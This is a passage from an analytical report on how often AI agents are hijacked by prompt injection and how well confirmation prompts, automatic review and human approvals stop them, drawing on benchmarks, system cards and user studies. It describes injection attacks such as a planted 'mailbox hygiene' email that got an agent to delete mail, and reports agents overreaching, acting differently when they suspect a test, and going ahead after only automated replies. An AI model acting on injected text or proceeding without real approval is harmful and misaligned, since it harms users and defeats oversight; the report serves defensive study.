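Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but that Anthropic's early testing found about 60% fewer such blocks than with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 would then handle more of the work itself, and more of any injected text, which alone may make it behave differently from Fable 5.1.

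A model's reasoning before it acts can raise or lower how often injected instructions succeed. With extended thinking, Opus 4.8's rate fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labeled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had allowed thinking, and Anthropic corrected the results in September.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

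The best available comparison between companies is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Its attacks come from public competitions like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models. In July, Anthropic used an edition with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and by September it was reporting results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if it causes a harmful action that the user could not undo, such as a data leak or a payment.

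The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. OpenAI supplied the figures for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol on the enlarged edition. Those figures are based on 1,810 attacks from the same competitions. Anthropic supplied all the other figures.

| Model | July edition | Enlarged edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
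| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Models have improved. OpenAI's newer model was hijacked about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol by the same attacks. On the July edition, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's September comparison still had rates between 24% and 53%. All the models in the table date from September 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

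Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on the enlarged edition, which suggests that the added attacks are harder, so the two columns should not be read as a trend. The fallback to an older model may also have contributed to Opus 5's worse result.

The small differences near the top of the table should also be read with some caution. Only five of 7,124 attack runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, so two or three more successes would have changed its rate noticeably. The companies also didn't all submit the same kind of system. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, but with the general safety filters on. OpenAI submitted a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled. As Anthropic understood it, the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, including any safeguards.

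All the attacks were also written for other models. Models that the competitors attacked directly tend to score worse, because the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic leaves them out to keep the ranking fair. The published rates therefore reflect the kind of attack available to a criminal who sends one email to thousands of people. A criminal who has studied the victim's particular model should do better. Against Opus 5, 0.4% of single attempts succeeded on the enlarged benchmark, compared with 90.93% with the stronger Shade.

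Developers also help run these tests. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic helped write the competition paper, as did employees of the British and American government institutes. Developers have access that outside researchers lack, and Anthropic did publish the 90.93% figure, but developers also decide which results go into a system card and which tests to retire.

### One model, six results

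Most of these choices are visible in the results for Opus 5 alone. The figures are for the model with thinking on. The browser figures come from the July card and the rest from the September card.

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Screen control, Shade | 0.18% | 1 of 14 within 200 |
| Coding, original Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 within 200 |
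| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 within 200 |
| Browser, no safeguards | 3.70% | 11 of 129 within 10 |
| Browser, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 within 10 |

The last row is the only one that includes safeguards built for prompt injection. Auto mode combines the probes with a second model that can block the agent's tool calls, so the zero is a result for the whole system, not for Opus 5 alone. The same safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. In September, Anthropic found no successful attacks against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on a revised set of 110 browser scenarios.

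Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is strong evidence that the true success rate for attacks of this kind is low, but if the rate were 2.3%, a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in 20. The attackers also had not adapted to the safeguards. The red-teamers developed the September attacks on an older model, and neither card describes an attempt to train an attacker against auto mode in the browser. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had shown similarly low attack success rates before someone tuned attacks to them.

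### Why academic tests give higher rates

University researchers tend to report more hijacking than the developers do. *It's a TRAP!* (Korgul and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on copies of real websites, with injected text that used persuasion techniques to draw the agent away from its task. The attacks worked on an average of 25% of tasks across six models. The rate was lowest for GPT-5, at 13%, and highest for DeepSeek-R1, at 43%. Small changes to the interface or the context often doubled the attacks' success rate.

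The difference is partly due to the models' age. TRAP tested models that were current in 2025, and GPT-5 came well before GPT-6 Astra, so TRAP's average is not comparable with Fable 5.1's 1.0%. It is also partly due to how serious the attacker's request is. Gray Swan's scenarios end in stolen data or lost money. A model may well refuse to wire money to a stranger but still let a page distract it from its task, so a test that counts every diversion will produce a higher success rate.

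*BrowseSafe++*, the benchmark of browsing agents described earlier, allows a closer comparison because it included Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also tested. In Anthropic's July browser test, without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 9 of 129 scenarios (7.0%) within ten attempts. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on the application succeeded at a similar rate, 7.90%. Both figures concern actions with lasting effects, but the attacks and the number of attempts differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The much higher *BrowseSafe++* rate for altered answers measures a different kind of harm.

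### From a test rate to a user's risk

These figures don't measure the chance that an agent will be hijacked on an ordinary day. Anthropic selects its browser environments so that the model always encounters the attack. Ruth's risk also depends on how often someone sends her agent a malicious message, which no benchmark measures.

The agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured hijack rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high, because a model that believes nothing is real may see no harm in obeying a planted email.

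These tests support the need for some safeguard outside the model, but they don't support human approval in particular, because no one in them was asked to approve anything. Readers of the results often infer a remedy from the hijack rate alone. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, for example, recommends that human approval stay mandatory for payments, data exports and destructive operations.

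Multiplying a low attack success rate from a system with automatic safeguards by 1 − *gd*, using a refusal rate from another study, would also give a misleading estimate of the remaining risk. The few attacks that get past a well-trained model and two filters are unlikely to be typical. They probably look more like ordinary work than the attacks that failed, and if so, a user would find them harder to spot. In signal detection terms, the user's sensitivity would be lowest for these attacks.

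## Developers' tests of whether agents ask before risky actions

Developers also test whether their agents ask before taking risky actions. OpenAI has published a series of figures for what it calls confirmation recall, which measures how often the agent asks for confirmation when the company's policy requires it.

Confirmation recall resembles coverage, *g* in the formula, but it is measured on ordinary tasks rather than on actions that an attacker has caused. A recall test of Ruth's agent might use a mailbox without the stranger's email. Ruth would ask the agent to email the allotment plan to her sister, and the developers would check that it pauses before sending.

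### Operator's mistakes

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI sorted Operator's possible actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to undo (*Operator System Card*, 2025). Operator had to ask before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event, and it had to refuse to trade stocks.

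Staff first ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind they expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those five, the model emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk. Nobody was attacking the agent, so these errors were overreach or plain mistakes. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

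OpenAI then tested the version with safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Average confirmation recall was 92%, meaning the agent skipped about one required confirmation in 12. The card does not give scores for individual categories. The average is a reasonable summary for mistakes the agent makes when no one is attacking it, but an attacker can look for the category in which the agent asks for confirmation least often.

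Recall also does not account for needless prompts. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its users would soon stop reading the prompts. OpenAI did not publish a rate of needless prompts, so the 92% figure does not show how many harmless requests a user would approve for each harmful one.

### The claim of a 90% reduction

According to the same card, OpenAI tried to reduce the risk from mistakes, mainly through confirmations, "which reduced the risk by approximately 90%". This figure refers to the kind of error found in the 100 ordinary tasks, though out of context it could be misread as a 90% fall in successful prompt injections. OpenAI tested prompt injection separately, with less impressive results.

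OpenAI reports no test of whether users refuse and does not explain how it arrived at 90%. By the formula, users would have to stop 98% of the mistakes they were asked about (0.90 ÷ 0.92) for 92% coverage to produce a 90% reduction. The company may have assumed that users would catch nearly all of these mistakes, or it may have given more weight to severe mistakes, which the agent may have flagged more reliably.

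For some mistakes, 98% seems optimistic. Ruth would probably notice if the agent were about to order the wrong dinner, but she might miss a wrong date on a reminder unless she checked it against her prescription. The card argues only that a confirmation gives the user "a chance to intervene". The experiment with 1,053 reviewers, described in the next section, directly tested how often people take that chance.

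### Operator under attack

For the injection test, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, the injections fooled the model in 62% of them. The rate fell to 47% with added instructions in the prompt, and to 23% for the final model, which also had extra training. These figures are closest to hijack rates. The 62% is high by design because the scenarios were chosen from past failures, and some of the improvement may be limited to attacks the developers already knew about. Staff who reviewed the final model's failures by hand judged only one truly concerning.

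The final figure may also include some benefit from asking. In OpenAI's published example of a defeated injection, a user tells Operator to check their Gmail. The agent finds an email with a link to a survey and asks the user whether to go ahead before opening it. But it describes the email as coming from the user, and the survey as one "that you requested me to complete". The user had made no such request, so the agent was repeating the attacker's story as fact in its confirmation prompt.

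This attack triggered a confirmation prompt, so coverage, as defined earlier, was perfect. It is less clear whether the user would have refused. A user who remembered giving no such instruction would be suspicious, but one in a hurry might assume they had forgotten about a survey.

Operator had two further safeguards that involved the user. On sensitive sites such as email services, "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, though a user can stay active on a page without reading what the agent is doing. The other safeguard was a separate model that monitored the screen for injected instructions and paused the agent when it suspected one. It caught all but one of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. After one of those sessions turned up new attacks, developers raised the share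 of attacks it caught from 79% to 99% in a day. It could have missed a larger share of attacks that nobody had yet found.

OpenAI claimed only that confirmations give modest protection against attackers. The card describes them, along with watch mode and refusals, as "speed bumps for potential attackers", which fits the earlier calculation for repeated attempts.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and access to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation recall of 91.0%, and reports that the true figure is higher because the test counted many correct cases as failures. On the same measure, the original Operator scored 90.8% and a later version built on OpenAI's o3 model scored 92.1%. OpenAI (2025) had trained that version on examples of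 when to confirm and when to refuse.

The company reported separate results for three kinds of critical action. ChatGPT agent asked 100.0% of the time before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. Staff also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might easily have shared sensitive data by accident, and it passed all eight.

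The agent was much less resistant to deliberate data theft. It resisted 78% of attacks when the sensitive data was already in the conversation and 67% when it would have had to fetch the data first. The o3 version of Operator had done better, at 80% and 75% respectively. OpenAI points out that these tests covered only the model, without the monitors and other safeguards around it.

The agent almost always asked before an ordinary payment, yet about a third of attempts at one kind of data theft succeeded against it. No test combined these two measurements, so they don't conflict. A combined test would count how many of the successful thefts had triggered a prompt first. The published figures are compatible with two outcomes. If the agent had asked in 91% of those thefts and users had always refused, the success rate would have dropped from 33% to about 3%. If the attacks had also stopped the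 agent from asking, it would have stayed at 33%.

### Scores since 2025

OpenAI continued the series in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which reported the scores below. A perfect score is 1.00.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
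| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

A developer can make a model much more resistant to injection without making it any better at asking before risky actions. The general score for asking has hardly changed since Operator's 92%, although the tests may not be identical. Over part of the same period, OpenAI's reported score for resisting known attacks delivered through connectors rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2.

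These models decide when to ask for confirmation by following a written policy that the software places in the prompt. OpenAI can change the rules quickly when it finds a problem, and companies that build on the models can supply their own, so the scores depend on what the policy requires. If a company's policy did not require confirmation before the agent shared a document, a test of recall would not count sharing one without asking as a miss.

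### Agents with and without a confirmation policy

In September 2026 OpenAI published a more useful comparison in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It tested the same models with and without the confirmation policy in simulated workplaces that had email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The tasks involved vague instructions, complicated permissions and items that were easy to confuse, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agent caused an outcome the user had not wanted.

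| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by 81% but data leaks by only 38%. This supports the earlier suspicion that confirmation prompts prevent unauthorised payments more reliably than data leaks.

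The policy helped GPT-6 Astra much less. Its overall rate fell by about 12%, and its rate of data leaks did not fall. The model was already careful without the policy, and its remaining errors may have been actions it didn't identify as risky. A rule about asking before risky actions would not have prevented such errors.

The test measured overreach and had no attacker planting instructions. OpenAI doesn't explain what happened after an agent asked. A lower rate of overreach could mean that a simulated user refused or that the agent stopped and waited. In either case, the figures don't measure how often real people would refuse.

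OpenAI included an automated attacker, GPT-Red, in its tests of dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that read new email as it arrives. GPT-Red had a copy of the dots' confirmation policy and could write its emails with that policy in mind. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, each of which mixed 166 malicious emails with 334 harmless ones. GPT-Red also failed in all 2,638 attempts in which it kept revising a single email based on the agent's reactions.

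In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly withheld the risky action and then notified or asked the user. This comes closer than any of the recall scores to showing that an agent asks when attacked. But OpenAI did not run the same attacks without the policy, and GPT-6 Astra resists most injections anyway, so the zeros don't show how much the asking contributed. Human red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the policy, and the changes fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

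### Asking and then going ahead

A recall score doesn't measure whether an agent waits for an answer after asking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges, with internet access apparently left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model often (81%) tried to ask for permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it recognized in its private reasoning that the messages were automated.

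Nobody had injected any instructions in this case, and the model may have guessed that the setting was a simulation. The fault still matters for confirmation prompts, because an agent that asks only by writing in the conversation can treat an automatic reply as a yes. Software that holds back the tool call until a person clicks a button prevents this.

OpenAI later dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, partly because the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. That model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agents carrying out tasks.

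### The Claude for Chrome pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers early access to an extension that let Claude operate their browser. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, calls permissions the first line of defence, including a prompt before Claude publishes something, makes a purchase or shares personal data. It also reports that new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. These figures do not show that users halved the rate by answering prompts.

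Anthropic says it ran all of these tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude acts without asking, apart from some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. The reduction came from measures that need no user, such as better standing instructions and a block on certain categories of website, rather than from confirmation prompts. Both percentages measure how often attacks worked on the agent and its automatic safeguards. Users who left confirmation prompts on may have been safer than the 11.2% figure suggests, but the tests don't show by how much.

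Willison, who noticed the mode and pointed out that Anthropic did not recommend it, still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate".

One attack that worked before the new safeguards was an email about "mailbox hygiene", written as if it came from the user's employer. It asked for emails to be deleted and said this needed "no additional confirmation". Claude deleted the user's emails. A model that decides for itself when to ask can in principle be persuaded not to, but this case doesn't prove that the phrase had that effect, because in autonomous mode Claude might have deleted the emails without it.

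Anthropic has since made confirmation prompts optional for most actions. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the browser extension now uses the same automatic review as Claude Code's auto mode, unless the user chooses to approve actions by hand. Anthropic also retired the pilot's injection test because none of the attacks in it still worked against its newest models.

### Clarifying questions

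An agent may also ask a question because it doesn't understand the task. If Ruth has two neighbours and tells her agent to send the allotment plan to her neighbour, the agent has to find out which one she means. *ASPI* (2026) tested whether missing information like this makes an agent easier to hijack.

The researchers reused AgentDojo's applications, user tasks, attackers' goals and scoring. For each pair of task and attacker's goal, they wrote a second version of the user's request with one detail missing. They also wrote the question the agent ought to ask and a harmless answer to it. They could then compare the same agent on the same pair with and without the need to clarify.

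Across 728 of these paired tests, attacks hijacked agents more often when the request was ambiguous. For o3, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0%. One plausible reason is that when a request is missing details, an agent is more likely to act on any text that seems to supply them.

*ASPI* tested clarifying questions, so it doesn't show that confirmation prompts make hijacking more likely. When a user answers a clarifying question, the agent is still deciding what to do, and new text will help determine its choice. A confirmation prompt comes after the agent has chosen an action, and the user can only allow or stop it. The test also used scripted answers, so it measured hijack rates but not whether a person would have spotted the attack.

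But the two kinds of question can look the same to a user, and an agent that is encouraged to check with people may ask more of both. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. The o3 figure comes from a much older model, and Astra may handle the same situation far better.

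## A controlled experiment with 1,053 reviewers and a planted dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which people doing coding tasks refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time. This refusal rate is *d* in the formula.

Anthropic published the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where it announced that automatic review would become the default for most new sessions. The company was therefore arguing against confirmation prompts at the time.

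### What the testers did

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

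Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Each person answered only one planted prompt, so the answers can reasonably be treated as independent. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 11.6% to 15.8%, so another random sample of similar testers would probably refuse at a similar rate. The interval doesn't account for the choice of commands, though. People might refuse a different set much more or less often, and Anthropic published no examples and did not say how many different commands it used.

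It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced. Someone who tests phone apps may not understand a command that deletes a database, even though the danger would be clear to a database engineer.

### The same commands under automatic review

Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automatic review, which blocked 937 (89%). The announcement gives both totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

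| | Automatic review blocked | Automatic review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and the automatic review agreed in 247 cases and disagreed in 806. In a paired comparison, only the disagreements help show which was better. If the two were equally good, the disagreements would split roughly evenly, but they split 800 to 6. The gap is 75.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 78.

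Pairing hardly narrows that interval compared with using two separate groups of 1,053 commands. Its advantage is that the automatic review can't have done better because it got easier commands. But if the study used only a handful of different commands, the 937 blocks may repeat a few decisions many times, and the 89% would be much less certain than the sample size suggests.

The paired table also shows that adding a person as a second check after the automatic review would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the automatic review allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

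This supports the earlier suspicion that attacks that get past automatic safeguards will be harder for users to spot. However, the 5.2% is based on only six refusals, and its confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The testers also answered every prompt in the session. Someone who saw only the few prompts left after an automatic review might read them more carefully.

### Refusals later in the session

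Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic review's block rate stayed flat. The direction of the testers' decline matches what Turan had assumed for a tiring reviewer.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the overall result, however. If every tester had refused as often as those early in a session, the refusal rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Roughly five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, and a break or a shorter session would not have fixed it.

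Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. Each tester saw one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than the same people over time. Testers who click through prompts quickly tend to reach their fiftieth sooner, so the later group may have contained more careless reviewers from the start. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the planted command appeared or how many testers were in each group.

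Testers may also have learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another one. In signal detection terms, a rise of 0.7 standard deviations in people's threshold for refusing would produce the fall from 17% to 5%. In the visual search experiments described earlier, the threshold shifted by 1.8 standard deviations when targets became rare. Rested people could therefore show the same decline if they came to believe that dangerous prompts almost never appear. The two explanations lead to similar advice, because cutting out harmless prompts would reduce both the tiredness and the expectation.

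For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

### Nothing of their own to lose

The strongest reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary users is that the testers had little reason to refuse. A command that wipes a disk would alarm someone working on a laptop full of their own files, but the testers were using a machine that someone else had set up for a study. They might reasonably have assumed that the command could do no harm there, which was true, and approved it to get on with the task. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' scrutiny depends on the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, among other things, and both were low here.

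This effect would have to be very large to close the gap with automatic review. Some of the 910 people who approved may have read the command, seen that it was dangerous and let it through only because the machine was disposable. The refusal rate on testers' own machines would reach 50% only if this were true of 42% of those 910, and would match the automatic review's 89% only if it were true of 87%. Asking the testers afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd would have helped settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

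It is harder to tell whether the evaluation itself made the result too high or too low. People who know they are being watched may take more care than usual, which would make 13.6% too high. But the testers believed they were in a coding study and may have focused on finishing the coding, which would make it too low. Hiding the real purpose was still the right choice. If Anthropic had told the testers to look for dangerous commands, it would have measured how well people spot one when they are trying to, and few people use a coding agent that way.

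The announcement also doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the 13.6% fits two very different explanations. The testers may have been good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, with a sensitivity of 2 as in the earlier example, but so reluctant to interrupt that they refused only 0.1% of harmless prompts. Or they may have refused 3% of harmless prompts, the same rate at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse prompts overall. Their sensitivity would then have been only about 0.8, which would suggest that many were not really reading the prompts.

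The missing number matters less for the automatic review, which wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in an earlier Anthropic test.

### Average users and careful ones

Anthropic set out to test whether automatic review is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The experiment suits that question but provides much less evidence about users who read every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that automatic review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. It calls switching to automatic review "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

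Anthropic has a commercial interest and chose what to compare and publish, which is a reason to want more detail but not to assume it miscounted. It may also have chosen the kinds of commands its review was built to block, since the review works from a list of dangerous categories, such as mass deletion and sending data outside the company. That would inflate the 89% figure, but it wouldn't explain why the testers approved so many of the same commands.

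Willison, who has criticised Anthropic's safety claims before, accepted the main point the day after the announcement, writing that constant requests to click "OK" will clearly not produce safe behavior. Willison also pointed out that the automatic review had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Willison planned to work on keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. The 1,053-tester study did not compare either kind of review with that approach.

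### From refusals to successful attacks

This experiment involved no attack on an agent, so there was no hijack rate to measure. Coverage was perfect because the study put the dangerous command in the confirmation prompt. To estimate attack success from the refusal rate, we have to take the hijack rate and coverage from elsewhere.

In the invented case from the theory section, 90 of the 100 hijacks trigger a prompt. If users refuse 13.6% of these prompts, they stop about 12 attacks. The other 88 succeed, compared with 55 at the refusal rate assumed in that section. If all 100 hijacks triggered a prompt, users would stop only one or two more. Against an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, the prompts would lower the chance of at least one success from 87.8% to 84.1%.

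A real attack could well do better than this, because attackers don't have to use a clearly dangerous command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command for rebuilding a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" does, so the command might delete only temporary files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another. The confirmation prompt would show the same words in both cases. Willison describes a similar trick, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of automatic review could stop it, and a person shown the command would probably approve it too.

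The planted command may also have been easier to notice than an injected one. Only the text in the confirmation prompt changed, so the agent's preceding messages presumably still described the original, harmless action. A hijacked agent can write an explanation that matches the injected action, as Operator did when it told its user that they had requested the survey.

On the other hand, users would find some attacks easier to refuse. Ruth does not need to understand shell commands to be surprised that her agent is trying to email her allotment plan to a stranger. She knows her own affairs far better than a tester knows a practice project, and she would mind if the document leaked.

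### A higher refusal rate in a smaller study

People refuse more often in other settings. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, refused 54 of 120 malicious requests (45%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones.

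That is more than three times the refusal rate in Anthropic's study, even though many of the malicious requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier. The volunteers had been told that their job was to judge requests, and they had only 12 to judge. They also saw a malicious request half the time, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

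The difference in frequency could explain the gap by itself. The volunteers' answers imply a sensitivity of about 1.3. If people with that sensitivity raised their threshold by one standard deviation, they would refuse about 13% of malicious requests, which is close to Anthropic's result. The shift in the visual search experiments was larger than one standard deviation. The calculation is rough because the tasks and the people were so different and there were only 20 volunteers.

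In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) also made unwanted actions common, at seven out of 18. People who approved each action themselves blocked well over a third of the unwanted ones. Ordinary users probably see harmful requests far less often than the people in either of these smaller studies, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in that respect.

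## Controlled experiments with people overseeing everyday tasks

In Yan's experiment, people who approved an assistant's actions one at a time refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their requests. The refusal rate among Anthropic's testers was 13.6%, but Yan's participants had no software background and were supervising errands instead of code. Yan also tested two ways of showing fewer prompts, and with one of them, people let through many more actions that they hadn't asked for.

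### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited US adults in August 2026 through UserTesting, a company that pays people to try out products, and excluded anyone who worked in software. Yan preregistered the study, recording the planned analysis before collecting the data. The 113 people who remained after exclusions each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of sorting out an inbox and calendar, getting to the airport and finalizing plans for a trip.

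The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven overreached, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model (Claude Sonnet 5) automatically reviewed each action and either allowed it or passed it to the user. The model allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking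 up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The automatic reviewer never blocked anything, so in the first two groups a person decided on every overreach action (100% coverage). The share of overreach blocked in those groups is therefore the refusal rate. In the third group, the 39.6% blocked includes both refusals and actions that a "never" rule stopped.

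People achieved these rates while still allowing most of the required actions, 94.1% in the first group and 96.9% in the second. Completion was also high with standing rules, where "never" rules blocked only 11 of 385 required actions.

The second group saw three harmless prompts each instead of 11, so most of its prompts were for overreach. If harmless prompts had been tiring people or teaching them to expect no problems, this group should have refused more often than the first. It refused slightly less often, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A session of 18 actions was probably too short for either effect to show.

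### What people approved

Averaging obscures a large difference between one action and the other six. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it. The percentages in the last column cover only people whose rule for that category was "ask".

| Overreach action | Every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
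| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Most people seem to have thought the call to the airport was helpful, which is hard to count as a failure of oversight. Without that call, the first group's refusal rate rises to about 68%.

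Overreach is an imperfect stand-in for an attack. Yan classified an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, whether or not the user would welcome it. Someone who approved the travel insurance may have wanted it. The approvals therefore include an unknown number of reasonable decisions, and people might refuse a payment to a stranger more often than they refused these offers.

But more than a third of the first group also approved the assistant's request to read their private messages, though none of the day's tasks required it. An attacker who wanted Ruth's messages would need her agent to make the same request.

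### Why standing rules blocked less

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules between them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones the user's decision until the prompt appears.

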